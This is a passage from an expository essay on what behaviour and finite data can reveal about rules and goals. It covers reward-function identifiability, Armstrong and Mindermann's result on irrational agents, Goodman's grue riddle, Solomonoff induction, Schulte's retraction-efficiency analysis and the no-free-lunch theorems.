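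On the patrol task, this used 0.147 gigabytes for the negative examples and about half the computing time, even though the learner went to depth 13. It sampled 200 candidates at each step and could query up to 250 pairs. In 96.6 per cent of thirty trials, the only candidates left by that depth were renamings of the true machine, while a learner that queried random pairs still had 378 candidates on average. In the warehouse, the random learner made no useful progress even by depth 20.

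Choosing the questions well saves data, memory and time, but it does not let the observer tell policy-equivalent machines apart, because the expert behaves the same way under each of them. The procedure stops only when all remaining candidates are renamings of one machine. Shehab and colleagues point out that it might stop sooner if it could detect that the remaining candidates are policy-equivalent.

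### Experts who may be mistaken

An observer in these experiments knows how the expert turns a goal into behaviour, but with people the observer usually doesn't. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what behaviour can reveal when both the goal and the method of pursuing it are unknown.

We can represent a person's goal by a reward function *R*, and their method by a planner *p*, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. For any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes the pair compatible with π, because one possible planner returns π whatever reward function it is given. So without assumptions about the planner, even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour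 can't rule out any goal.

Suppose a courier reliably fetches coffee and takes it to the office. Several pairs fit everything she does:

- She wants the coffee to arrive and is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants the coffee not to arrive, and her planner does at every step what serves her wishes worst.
- She wants nothing, and walks this route whatever her goals are.
- Her reward at each moment is 1 for the step she is about to take and 0 for any other, and she greedily takes the best next step.

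The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. By this measure, the last two pairs are at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. The shortest program for any compatible pair can be extended to apply the planner to the reward function, which gives the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into either of these degenerate pairs.

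The explanation that the courier hates coffee is hardly more complex than the explanation that the courier wants it. We can replace any planner *p* and reward function *R* with −*p* and −*R*, where −*R* reverses all the rewards and −*p* reverses them back before planning, which leaves the behaviour unchanged. This adds only two minus signs, so simplicity is not enough to distinguish a person's goals from their opposite.

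Program length depends on the programming language, just as state counts depend on the choice of letters. One could design a language that encodes the sensible pair as a single 0 and needs very long programs for all the others. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like reversing a reward function take short programs. The restriction is hard to object to, because the only alternative is to build the right answer into the language.

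They also claim that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. They support this conjecture with qualitative arguments. A realistic planner would have to include, for instance, how far an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less for wine. People's judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and one person's judgement can change with the order of the questions. The conjecture seems plausible, but the result about reversed goals does not depend on it.

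Watching the courier in a new building can show whether she follows the coffee rule or the mail rule. But watching her in more buildings cannot distinguish a courier who wants to deliver coffee and plans well from one who wants the opposite and always chooses the plan that serves her goal worst, because both deliver coffee every time. Kripke's dispute over Smith's sums has the same structure, since Smith's answers fit both addition with mistakes and a different function computed correctly.

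Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these. People must already share some of them, because they often agree about one another's aims and mistakes. Quite weak assumptions can rule out some explanations. If we assume that the courier does better at getting what she wants than someone who moves at random, we can exclude the coffee-hater, but not the greedy courier who gets a reward for each step she takes.

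### How much remains when the planner is known

Later work holds the planner fixed and characterises exactly which reward functions remain possible. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a source of evidence as a function *f* from reward functions to data. If *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂), the learner cannot distinguish *R*₁ from *R*₂ even with unlimited data. This ambiguity is harmless if the learner needs the reward function only to find some *g*(*R*), such as a best policy, and reward functions that give the same data also give the same *g*(*R*).

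Potential shaping changes a reward function but often leaves no trace in behaviour. It gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*) and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

The other change, *S*′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a robot takes a lift that stops at the first or second floor with equal probability. Rewarding it with 2 at either floor leads to the same behaviour as rewarding it with 4 at the first and 0 at the second, because both average 2. Rewards for steps that can never happen can take any value without affecting behaviour. In the corridor, for example, a penalty of a thousand for walking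 straight from the coffee machine to the office would have no effect.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for two standard models of an imperfect agent, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when these two changes turn one into the other. One model is the entropy-seeking expert that Shehab and colleagues assume. The other is the Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)), where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward it can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. Reward functions related in this way rank all policies identically in the environment where the observer watched the agent, so inferring the wrong one does no harm there.

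A perfect agent reveals less than one that errs in a known way. If a courier always takes the best route, an observer cannot tell whether the second-best route would add a minute or ruin the delivery. A Boltzmann-rational courier would take the second-best route often in the first case and almost never in the second. So if a perfect agent takes every optimal action some of the time, an observer can learn which policies are best, but in almost all environments cannot learn how the other policies compare.

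Skalse and Abate show that the guarantee fails if the environment changes so that the results of actions differ in even one state. The reward functions that fit the old behaviour can then disagree about what is best. If the lift now always stops at the second floor, and taking the stairs earns 1, the lift is best under one of the two reward functions above and the stairs are best under the other. Whatever behaviour the observer saw, two of the reward functions that fit it are as far apart in the new environment as the measure of distance allows. The same holds if the discount factor changes, unless actions have no influence on what happens next.

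These are worst-case results about all possible reward functions. They show that a reward function learned from behaviour in one environment isn't guaranteed to work in another, not that it will usually fail there. Combining evidence from several environments reduces the ambiguity. Considering only small reward machines over a fixed set of events would also exclude many troublesome rivals, though the corridor shows that some remain.

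Skalse and Abate also work out how wrong the observer can be about the planner. An observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational will still correctly infer which policies are best in the same environment, provided the agent takes every action some of the time and the best ones most often. To rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about β. An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no such margin for error, and even a mild mistake about the discount factor or the results of actions can make the inferred reward function very wrong.

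A usable assumption, weaker than perfect rationality, is that in each situation the actions people take most often are the best ones for their goals. Behaviour can't confirm this, because the observer sees only which actions are most frequent. The assumption is also false of anyone with a systematic bias, such as a courier who usually forgets that the lift is slow at noon.

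## Is there a principled reason to prefer the ordinary rule?

Almost everyone who has seen four green emeralds expects the fifth to be green, and almost everyone who has seen a hundred deliveries approved expects the hundred-and-first to count as well. The theorems described so far support these expectations only if someone first limits the number of states, fixes the labels or supplies a teacher who can answer questions about unseen cases. Goodman's entrenchment supports them only by appeal to habit. Philosophers and learning theorists have offered other reasons to prefer the ordinary rule, arguing that it is simpler than its rivals, that its terms match real divisions in the world, or that conjecturing it is the most efficient way to find the truth.

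### How much simpler is "all green"?

The automaton for "all green" has two states, but the one for "all grue(1,000)" has 1,001, because an automaton can store a count only by having a separate state for each value. A computer program can express the same exception with a few fixed instructions and the number 1,000, which has ten binary digits. The penalty therefore grows in proportion to *t* if we count states, but only in proportion to the logarithm of *t* if we count bits.

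Program length also depends on the date chosen. Most programming languages can express a million more briefly than an arbitrary number such as 739,418, so grue(1,000,000) is simpler by this measure than grue(739,418), although its automaton has more states.

The number of states a rule needs depends on what the log records. Suppose every entry records whether *t* has passed, as well as the colour of the stone. The automaton for "all grue(*t*)" then doesn't need to count. It accepts as long as the entries are green before *t* and blue after it, which takes two states, the same as "all green". The delivery robot's rules also become closer in size. If the log includes an event for completing the hundredth delivery, the reward machine for the hundred-delivery rule needs three states (empty-handed, carrying coffee and finished) instead of 201.

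A new calculation shows how a penalty in bits affects predictions. Before seeing any stones, a gemologist gives half her confidence to "all green" and divides the other half among the grue hypotheses, halving a hypothesis's share for every bit it takes to write its date. She writes the dates in a standard code that puts zeros in front of the binary number to mark its length, so 5 takes five bits and 1,000 takes nineteen. After four green stones, she gives a probability of 38/39 that the fifth will be green. After 999, she gives a probability of about one in 525,000 that the next will be blue.

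The second gemologist, who writes *G* for grue(5) and *B* for bleen(5), can use the same code. She gives "*G* every time" a probability of 1/2 and divides the rest among the rules "*G* before step *t* and *B* from then on". After the same four stones, she gives blue a probability of 38/39 for the fifth. Counting bits gives a smaller penalty than counting states, but relabelling the stones can reverse it in the same way.

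### The invariance theorem

Program length is supposed to have an advantage over state counts here, because of a result called the invariance theorem. Let *K*_U(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that outputs the sequence *x* in programming language U, and *K*_V(*x*) the same for language V. If each language can express every computation, there is a constant *c* such that, for every sequence *x*,

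|*K*_U(*x*) − *K*_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*

The proof uses an interpreter, written in U, that runs programs written in V. Placing this interpreter in front of the shortest V program for *x* gives a U program for *x*, so *K*_U(*x*) exceeds *K*_V(*x*) by at most the interpreter's length. The same argument works with U and V swapped. The constant *c* is the length of the longer interpreter, so it depends on the two languages but not on *x*.

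When two languages rank a pair of rules differently, the constant is always large enough to allow the reversal. Suppose U makes "all green" shorter than "all grue(5)" by *a* bits, and V makes "all grue(5)" shorter by *b* bits. Moving from U to V then shifts the gap between the two lengths by *a* + *b* bits. Neither length can change by more than *c*, so *c* must be at least half of *a* + *b*. The theorem therefore limits the size of such disagreements but does not rule any of them out.

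*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) explains when the constant in "up to a constant" matters. If we fix two languages and then look at longer and longer sequences, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks to zero. A constant of 1,000 bits, spread over a million emeralds, is a thousandth of a bit per stone. But if we start with a particular sequence and then choose the languages, its two complexities can differ by any amount. The gemologist is in this second position, because she has only four stones and her prediction for the fifth depends on a gap of a few bits between two total lengths rather than on an average per stone. For any notebook of *n* stones, someone can design a language in which grue(*n* + 1) is the short hypothesis. Even with real programming languages, an interpreter for one written in another usually takes thousands of bits.

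Weighting hypotheses by length still limits how badly a gemologist can do. Suppose that on each step she loses −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability she gave to the colour that appeared. Sterkenburg proves that if she initially gives a hypothesis weight *w*, her total loss on any sequence exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most −log₂ *w*. The second gemologist gave "all green" a weight of 1/64. If all emeralds are green, that hypothesis loses nothing, so she can lose at most six bits in total. Each time she gives the true colour a probability of one half or less, she loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most six times. It happens once, at the fifth stone, where she loses about 5.3 bits.

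The same bound holds for the first gemologist if the emeralds turn out to be grue. The bound is a merit of the method, but it has little to do with simplicity, since it holds for anyone who gives every candidate some weight. It also grows as the weight on the true candidate shrinks, so a sufficiently contrived vocabulary makes it useless in practice.

### The universal version

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff extended this idea to every pattern that a computer could produce. When a machine that can run any program is fed random coin tosses as its program, the probability of a sequence is the chance that the machine's output begins with it. A particular program of *n* bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ of coming up, so sequences with short programs get more probability. Whichever machine it uses, the resulting predictor converges to the truth on every sequence that some program generates, including "all green"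 and "all grue(*t*)" for every *t*.

Some advocates of Solomonoff's predictor regard it as a solution to the problem of induction. Sterkenburg's survey is more sceptical, partly because nobody can run the predictor. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Given any computable predictor, we can always make the next stone a colour to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem only because it is not computable, and any computable approximation to it loses the guarantee of learning every computable pattern.

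Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs explains why these predictors succeed. The same class of predictors results from taking weighted averages over hypotheses, with any computable choice of positive weights, and from replacing the fair coin with many other sources of randomness. Some of these descriptions give short programs no special role. The predictors succeed because they give some weight to every hypothesis in a very large class. Sterkenburg reports that many see the choice of machine as a main challenge for the theory. For any two of these predictors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge, though no program can generate such a sequence.

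This criticism seems right about the long run. A preference for simplicity might still be useful in the short run, where convergence doesn't help, but there the choice of machine determines what counts as simple.

### Does vocabulary matter less for larger theories?

Computational complexity theory suggests a way to limit how much a hypothesis's simplicity depends on vocabulary. Complexity theorists study how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, and they care much less about constants than about rates of growth. A speaker who has no word for green can define it once, in terms of grue, bleen and a date, and then reuse the definition. Her statement of a large theory will be longer than ours by the length of a few definitions, however large the theory is. Vocabulary can therefore make a big difference to the relative length of a hypothesis about emeralds, which takes only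 a few words, but almost none to that of a theory that takes a million bits to state.

The argument does not hold for languages that differ in what they can express. Each extra binary digit in *t* adds one bit to a program for "all grue(*t*)" but doubles the number of states in the automaton. No fixed set of definitions can make up for this difference, so for large problems the choice between counting states and counting bits matters far more than the choice between "green" and "grue".

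This helps somewhat when a scientist compares theories of very different sizes. It helps less with Goodman's riddle, because his rival hypotheses are always close in length. Two theories of a million bits each may differ only in their predictions for the fifth emerald. Their lengths then differ by only a few bits, and a change of language can reverse their order as easily as it does for the short hypotheses.

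### Naturalness

The dependence on a language would do no harm if one language were the right one to measure in. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), the American philosopher David Lewis gave a reason to think that one is. He takes any class of things to correspond to a property, so there are as many grue-like properties as green-like ones. But he holds that a small minority of properties are natural. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and there are just enough natural properties to describe the world without redundancy. His examples are the properties that physics looks for, such as mass and charge.

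Naturalness comes in degrees. A property is more natural if a shorter chain of definitions connects it to the perfectly natural ones, such as mass and charge. The chain for green is long, and the chain for grue is longer, since grue is defined using green, blue and a date. Goodman observed that "green" and "grue" are interdefinable, so the two languages are symmetrical. Lewis can accept this, because he locates the asymmetry in the world. On this view, program length should be measured in a language whose basic words name natural properties.

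Lewis used naturalness mainly to explain what people think and mean. On his account, a person's behaviour fits many interpretations, and the correct one best combines fit with naturalness. This explains why people count as expecting emeralds to be green rather than grue, and why the woman in Kripke's example meant plus rather than quus. Kripke's complaint about simplicity does not apply to this proposal, because Lewis offers naturalness as part of what makes it true that she meant plus. She does not have to know that addition is natural in order to mean it, any more than she has to know the chemistry of water to talk about water. The proposal would not satisfy anyone who, like Kripke, also requires that her meaning justify her answer.

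The proposal is harder to use in Goodman's riddle, because a learner has to act on it. If grue(5) had been the natural property all along, the gemologist's first four stones would have looked exactly the same, and she would have been just as convinced that green is the natural one. Physics does not help much. Physicists explain green by the light that things reflect, and their explanation mentions no date, but the observations that confirmed it were made before *t* and fit an altered physics that changes at *t* just as well. So we find out which properties are natural by projecting some predicates and not others, and the gemologist wanted help choosing which predicates to project.

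A defender of naturalness could reply that the learner needs only to be tuned to the natural properties, not to know that she is. Evolution might have done the tuning, since animals that sorted the world badly would have starved. But an animal that projects grue(*t*) for a date still to come has eaten the same berries as its neighbours and avoided the same snakes, so natural selection has had no difference in behaviour to act on. Perhaps such an animal would need a more elaborate brain, with a clock in it, and evolution would have selected against the extra complexity. This is plausible, though "more elaborate" has to mean more elaborate by the standard of our present physics.

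Naturalness would explain why it is right to project "green" rather than "grue", but it gives no one a way to check that "green" is the natural predicate. That is enough for a philosopher who wants to know whether there is an objective difference between green and grue, but it doesn't help the person with the notebook choose between them.

For the delivery robot, there may be no relevant difference in the world. Coffee and mail are about equally far removed from fundamental properties such as mass and charge, and so are the office and the room behind door 12. Physics gives no reason to think that the person in charge wants one more than the other.

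### Reaching the truth with few changes of mind

Schulte (2001), in *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, asks which way of forming conjectures best serves someone who wants to reach the truth, reach it soon, and retract as few conjectures as possible. This approach does not rely on short descriptions or privileged properties.

A data stream is an infinite sequence of observations, such as the colours of all the emeralds a gemologist will ever examine. Schulte sets aside unexamined emeralds, so "all emeralds are green" is true of exactly one data stream, as is "all emeralds are grue(*t*)" for each *t*. The gemologist's background assumptions are the set of data streams she thinks possible. As before, a method is reliable if it settles on the truth on every stream in that set.

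Data-minimality is one of two standards that Schulte adds to reliability. A reliable method is data-minimal if no other reliable method settles on the truth at least as early on every possible stream of observations and earlier on some. Schulte proves that a reliable method is data-minimal exactly when, at every point, it has a definite conjecture that it would keep for ever if the observations went a certain way. A method that waits for more evidence before making a conjecture is therefore not data-minimal.

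The other standard concerns retractions, which occur when a method gives up a conjecture. Schulte compares methods by the largest number of retractions that any possible stream could force.

If the only candidates are "all green" and one grue hypothesis, the two standards conflict. A cautious gemologist who says nothing before *t* never has to retract. One who says "all green" from the start may have to retract once, but if she is right she reaches the truth much earlier. Schulte remarks that caution is attractive if *t* is a week away and less so if it is twenty years away.

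The conflict disappears if the candidates are "all green" and every "all grue(*t*)". Schulte, with Kevin Kelly, proves that only one method is then reliable, data-minimal and best on retractions. It is to say "all green" until a blue stone appears and then to name the grue hypothesis that fits. The argument goes as follows:

1. This method retracts at most once, when the first blue stone appears, so a rival that might have to retract twice is worse.
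2. If only green stones appear, any reliable method must say "all green" sooner or later, since that might be the truth.
3. Suppose a method says "all green" only after several green stones. Because it may not wait in silence, it was naming some grue hypothesis before that, so saying "all green" is already a retraction.
4. A blue stone may still appear after that, which forces another retraction.
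5. The method must therefore say "all green" at once. When a blue stone appears, only one candidate is left, and a data-minimal method has to name it immediately.

The following table compares this method with two others on three of the possible streams.

| Method | If all are green | If all are grue(5) | If all are grue(7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All green" until a blue stone appears | right from the start, no retractions | right from step 5, one retraction | right from step 7, one retraction |
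| Only what the evidence proves | never names the truth | right from step 5, no retractions | right from step 7, no retractions |
| "All grue(5)" until refuted, then as in the top row | right from step 5, one retraction | right from the start, no retractions | right from step 7, two retractions |

This is much stronger than identification in the limit, which permits any conjecture for the first million stones. It also doesn't depend on vocabulary. Each stream in one gemologist's notebook corresponds to exactly one in the other's, so translating a method from one notation to the other changes neither the time it takes nor the number of retractions it makes. A grue-speaker who calculates correctly will therefore agree that the best method predicts a green stone next.

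Finite evidence can establish any of the grue hypotheses, but never "all green". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a measure of simplicity built on this difference. Hypotheses that some finite evidence could establish get rank 0. We then remove them, give rank 1 to those that evidence could establish among the rest, and so on. Higher ranks count as simpler. All the grue hypotheses get rank 0 and "all green" gets rank 1. The ranks depend only on which observations rule out which hypotheses, so both gemologists will calculate the same ranks. A method that revises its conclusion as rarely as possible adopts a hypothesis only if it is the single simplest one that fits the evidence.

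This seems a better measure of simplicity here than states or bits, because it comes with a reason to prefer the hypothesis it ranks highest. That reason concerns the efficiency of inquiry and does not make "all green" any more likely to be true. Schulte's *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference* (2005) leaves open whether adopting a hypothesis means believing it or only working with it. A gemologist could accept the argument, adopt "all green" as her working conjecture, and still have no view about how to bet on the fifth stone.

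### What happens if the candidates change

Schulte's result depends on the list of candidates. Suppose the list includes "all green" but "all grue(*t*)" only for *t* up to 100. Schulte shows that two data-minimal methods then tie on retractions, and one of them is to conjecture "all grue(100)" until something refutes it. The delivery robot could easily be in this position. If the person in charge is running a trial of at most a hundred deliveries, and her rule might lapse after any of them or never, the hundred-delivery rule does as well by Schulte's standards as "coffee, then office".

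A more serious test applies his reasoning to a new list of hypotheses, taken from the second gemologist's notebook. To her, the obvious hypotheses are "*G* every time" and, for each date *t*, "*G* before *t* and *B* from then on". In our colours, "*G* every time" is "all grue(5)", and the version that switches at step 5 is "all green". The versions that switch later describe emeralds that are green up to step 4, blue for a while, and then green for good. On this list a green fifth stone proves "all green", but no number of blue stones from step 5 on can prove "all grue(5)". The proof above still holds if the two colours are exchanged from step 5. The only efficient method is now to conjecture "all grue(5)" after four green stones and predict that the next will be blue.

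If she treats the hypotheses on both lists as possible, "all green" and "all grue(5)" have the same rank. Any conjecture she makes before seeing the fifth stone could then lead to two retractions, while waiting until she has seen it could lead to only one.

| Candidates | Efficient conjecture after four green stones |
|---|---|
| "All green" and every "all grue(*t*)" | "all green" |
| "All grue(5)" and every later or earlier switch to bleen(5) | "all grue(5)" |
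| Both lists together | none, because of a tie |

So translating the problem changes nothing, but speakers of the two languages may start with different problems because their vocabularies differ. If we asked each to list the ways emeralds might depart from a simple pattern, the English speaker would give the first list and the grue speaker would just as sincerely give the second.

Schulte published his analysis of the riddle in 1999, and David Chart replied the following year in *Schulte and Goodman's Riddle*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, both discuss versions of the riddle in which Schulte's kind of analysis favours projecting grue after a run of green emeralds. Schulte does not treat this as a refutation. In his 2001 paper, he writes that the asymmetry between the hypotheses depends on which ones we are willing to consider, and he calls this a pragmatic factor. On his view,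 which method is best depends on the inquirer's aims and assumptions.

That answer is consistent and accurately describes what the analysis does. Whether it solves the riddle depends on what Goodman was asking. Schulte has shown that projecting green is the only efficient course for someone who already thinks the possible exceptions are single, permanent departures from green. Goodman's appeal to entrenchment did not show this. But someone who doubts that exceptions should be thought of that way still faces the original problem, now as a question about which streams are possible.

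One way to weaken the dependence is to allow more streams. If the emeralds may change colour up to *n* times, in either direction, the candidates include both of the lists above once *n* is at least 2. Schulte shows that projecting green after a run of green stones is again the only efficient method, and that it needs at most *n* retractions. This assumption still depends on counting changes between green and blue, though it looks more neutral. A grue-speaker who allows at most *n* changes between *G* and *B* has a different set of streams, because two stones of the same colour at steps 4 and 5 count as a change for her. She excludes a stream with *n* changes of colour, none of them at step 5, because it has *n* + 1 changes by her count. The efficient method for her set makes the opposite prediction about the fifth stone.

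The limit on changes matters too. Kelly devised a version called Hypergrue, in which, if the first change comes at step *t*, up to *t* more can follow. A reliable method still exists, but no fixed number of retractions is always enough, so minimising the worst-case number no longer favours any method.

### Should every change of mind count?

Schulte's argument treats all retractions alike. But the gemologist who starts with "all grue(5)" and moves to "all green" has abandoned a falsehood, which seems less regrettable than abandoning a truth. Konstantin Genin and Kevin Kelly (2015), whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, propose counting only changes that abandon a truth, which they call regressive.

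With this weaker standard, the argument no longer singles out green. If all emeralds are green, a gemologist can first adopt one grue hypothesis after another without making a regressive change, because each of them is false. She only has to adopt "all green" eventually and then keep it until a blue stone appears. The same standard does rule out conjecturing an unseen white raven when the question is whether all ravens are black. The rivals there are "all ravens are black" and "some raven is not black", and a method that starts with the second may be right, give it up after a run of black ravens, and then have to return to it.

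Avoiding regressive changes is the more compelling aim, since nobody wants to give up a true belief for a false one. Efficiency favors green only if we also want to avoid replacing one false belief with another. People do want to avoid this in practice, because a scientific community that changes its theory has to retrain its members and rebuild its equipment. The preference for green therefore depends on the effort of changing theories, and someone who could change her mind without effort would have no reason to share it.

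### A link to statistical learning

Daniel Steel argued in 2009 that this kind of analysis agrees with statistical learning theory about Goodman's riddle. Statistical learning theory describes how many random examples a learner needs before a rule that fits them is probably accurate on most new cases. This depends on the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of cases on which the candidate rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. The lower it is, the fewer examples the learner needs.

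For "all green" and every "all grue(*t*)", the VC dimension is 1. At any single step, some candidate predicts green and another predicts blue, but no candidate predicts blue at one step and green at a later one. If the stones may change colour up to *n* times, counting a blue first stone as a change, the VC dimension is *n*, because the pattern over *n* steps that needs the most changes, alternating from blue, needs exactly *n*. This is also the number of retractions that Schulte's best method may need. One theory measures errors on random cases and the other measures changes of mind, so the match is some evidence that both reflect a real feature of the list of candidates.

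The VC dimension alone gives no reason to prefer green to grue, because any single hypothesis has dimension 0. A learner who starts with "all green" and adds the grue hypotheses later is therefore in the same position as one who starts with "all grue(5)" and adds the others. The theory also assumes that the examples and the new cases come at random from the same source. A random sample of emeralds from all times would include some from after *t*, and a handful of those would distinguish green from grue. The gemologist's first four stones are not such a sample, since all of them come from before step 5.

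## Do the identifiability theorems add anything to the philosophers' arguments?

People who know both literatures give four answers. Some say that the theorems only restate in symbols what Goodman, Quine and Wittgenstein had already shown. Others say that the theorems supply what the philosophers never worked out, such as how much evidence fixes a rule and how hard the rule is to find. Sceptics about meaning reply that no theorem about learning a rule helps until someone explains what makes it the rule. Some philosophers hold that the important decisions come before any theorem applies, when someone chooses the event names, the candidate rules and the standard of correctness.

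### The case that the theorems only restate the puzzles

The proof that infinitely many automata fit any finite sample uses Goodman's construction, with a trace outside the sample in place of the hundredth marble.

The philosopher W. V. Quine made an argument about translation that parallels the results about what behaviour cannot reveal. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language who say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit". Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at an undetached part of one. Quine argued that rival translations could fit everything the speakers were disposed to say. Similarly, two reward machines fit an expert's behaviour equally well if the expert would act identically under both.

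A defender of this view can explain the positive theorems too. Each of them singles out a rule only because an assumption has already excluded its rivals. A limit of five states led one gemologist to expect a green stone and the other a blue one, so the limit had already determined what each would predict. Belot (2020) notes in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* that philosophers and scientists widely came to accept during the last century that learning from experience requires background biases in favour of some hypotheses. He thinks the idea is arguably already in Leibniz.

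This is fair, at least to the conclusions of the negative theorems. But a theorem also states the conditions under which its conclusion holds, which are informative. Quine's argument does not show the linguist which further evidence would separate two translations. The result about reward machines does, because it is relative to an environment, and opening one door in the corridor separates the coffee rule from the mail rule. Quine also concluded that no fact makes one translation right, whereas the theorem implies only that a certain kind of evidence does not show which machine is right.

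### No free lunch

The best-known negative results are the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. They apply to every possible learning method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with bowls of oatmeal on three mornings, but three emeralds would serve equally well.

A gemologist predicts whether each of three stones will be green or blue before she sees it. Her method must specify a first prediction, a second for each possible colour of the first stone, and a third for each of the four possible colour sequences of the first two. That is seven predictions, so there are 128 possible methods. At each step, exactly one of the two colours matches the method's prediction, so each pattern of hits and misses occurs on exactly one of the eight possible colour sequences. Every method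 is therefore right three times on one sequence, twice on three, once on three, and never on one. If the eight sequences are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average, including one that predicts blue after every green stone.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. For example, cross-validation, a standard way to choose between methods, holds back some of the data, tests each method on it and keeps the one that predicts best. On Wolpert's average, this does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the one that predicts worst. He added that he was claiming only that nobody could formally justify preferring one algorithm without assumptions about the world, not that algorithms perform equally well in practice.

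The average depends on treating all sequences as equally likely. Under that assumption, the next stone after 999 green emeralds still has a one-half probability of being blue, so past stones are no evidence about future ones. Rao, Gordon and Spears made this criticism in 1995, describing the assumption as a universe in which learning is impossible. Gerhard Schurz pointed out that, over infinite sequences, it gives probability one to the set of sequences that no program can generate. Anyone who adopts it is therefore certain, before seeing any emeralds, that they are not all green, and not all grue(*t*) for any *t*.

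By a new calculation, this weighting is also the only one that favours neither "green" nor any version of "grue". Under a neutral weighting, exchanging green and blue from step *t* onwards must leave every sequence's probability unchanged, whatever *t* is. Exchanging the colours from step 5 onwards, and then again from step 6 onwards, changes only the fifth stone. The same works for any other stone, so changing any single stone must leave the probability unchanged. Such changes can turn any sequence into any other of the same length, so all sequences of a given length must be equally likely. Anyone who expects to learn from emeralds therefore has to favour some vocabularies over others.

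Wolpert defended the uniform weighting by arguing that as many alternative weightings favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that counting the alternatives weights them equally too, so the same objection applies to the count. Wolpert also held that anyone who prefers an algorithm must show that the true weighting suits it, to which Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he must first justify his own weighting. It is also unclear what a probability for a "learning situation" would mean. If it is someone's degree of belief, the uniform choice has no special justification, and if it is a physical chance, we need an account of the process that produces learning situations.

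A weaker theorem holds without that assumption. For any method that takes only data as input, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. Suppose the person in charge of the delivery robot labels twenty traces, drawn at random with repetition from the 40 traces of three events or fewer. On average, about 24 of the 40 never come up. Averaged over every possible way of assigning verdicts, a learner gets half of those 24 wrong, which is 30 per cent of the whole list. Some assignment must be at least as bad as the average, so for every learner there is a rule on which its expected error is at least 30 per cent. Another learner, which always names that rule, makes no mistakes on it. The proof uses the average over rules only to show that a bad case exists, so it doesn't assume that the person in charge picked her rule at random.

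### Why some learners are still better than others

Belot proves results that use no average. His learners see an endless sequence made up of two symbols and predict each symbol before it appears. A learner succeeds on a sequence if, from some point on, all of its predictions are right.

The method "predict the colour of the last stone" succeeds on every sequence that eventually settles on one colour, including "all green" and every "all grue(*t*)". The opposite method, "predict the colour that the last stone was not", succeeds on sequences that eventually alternate, so the two never succeed on the same sequence. Belot shows that every method has such an "evil twin", which succeeds only where the original fails.

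A gemologist can do better than either of these two methods, though, by following one until it makes a mistake, then the other until it makes a mistake, and so on. If either method would eventually always be right on her sequence, she will at some point stop switching and make no more mistakes, so she learns everything that either method learns. Likewise, "predict the colour of the last stone" learns everything that "always predict green" learns and much more. Some learners are therefore strictly better than others by this standard, but Belot shows that none is best, because for any learner he can construct another that succeeds on further sequences. These improvements don't affect Wolpert's average, because the uniform weighting gives probability zero to the set of sequences that each such method learns.

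The results still leave Goodman's riddle open. Suppose the gemologist who writes *G* for grue(5) and *B* for bleen(5) also follows the method "predict the last letter". Her predictions match her colleague's at every step except the fifth, where she predicts blue after a green stone. Because they differ at only one step, the two succeed on the same sequences, so comparing where methods eventually succeed cannot separate them.

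Belot also shows that each method fails on far more sequences than it learns. Given a finite notebook, a method predicts the rest of the sequence, so it has one predicted sequence for each notebook. The finite notebooks can be put in a numbered list, so the predicted sequences can be too, but the set of all infinite sequences cannot.

A more lenient standard allows a method to make mistakes forever, provided that they become vanishingly rare. Each method then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but failure is still typical in the following sense. Suppose two players take turns extending the notebook by any finite number of stones, and the second wants the method to fail. On each of her turns, she can add enough stones that contradict the method's predictions to make at least half of its predictions so far wrong, so the mistakes never become rare. Belot gets similar results for learners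 who forecast probabilities, and for computable learners facing computable sequences.

These results concern learners who rule nothing out. A learner who assumes that each stone comes from a process with a fixed, unknown chance of green can easily estimate that chance. Belot concludes that adopting a method of learning means betting on what the world is like.

### What the theorems add

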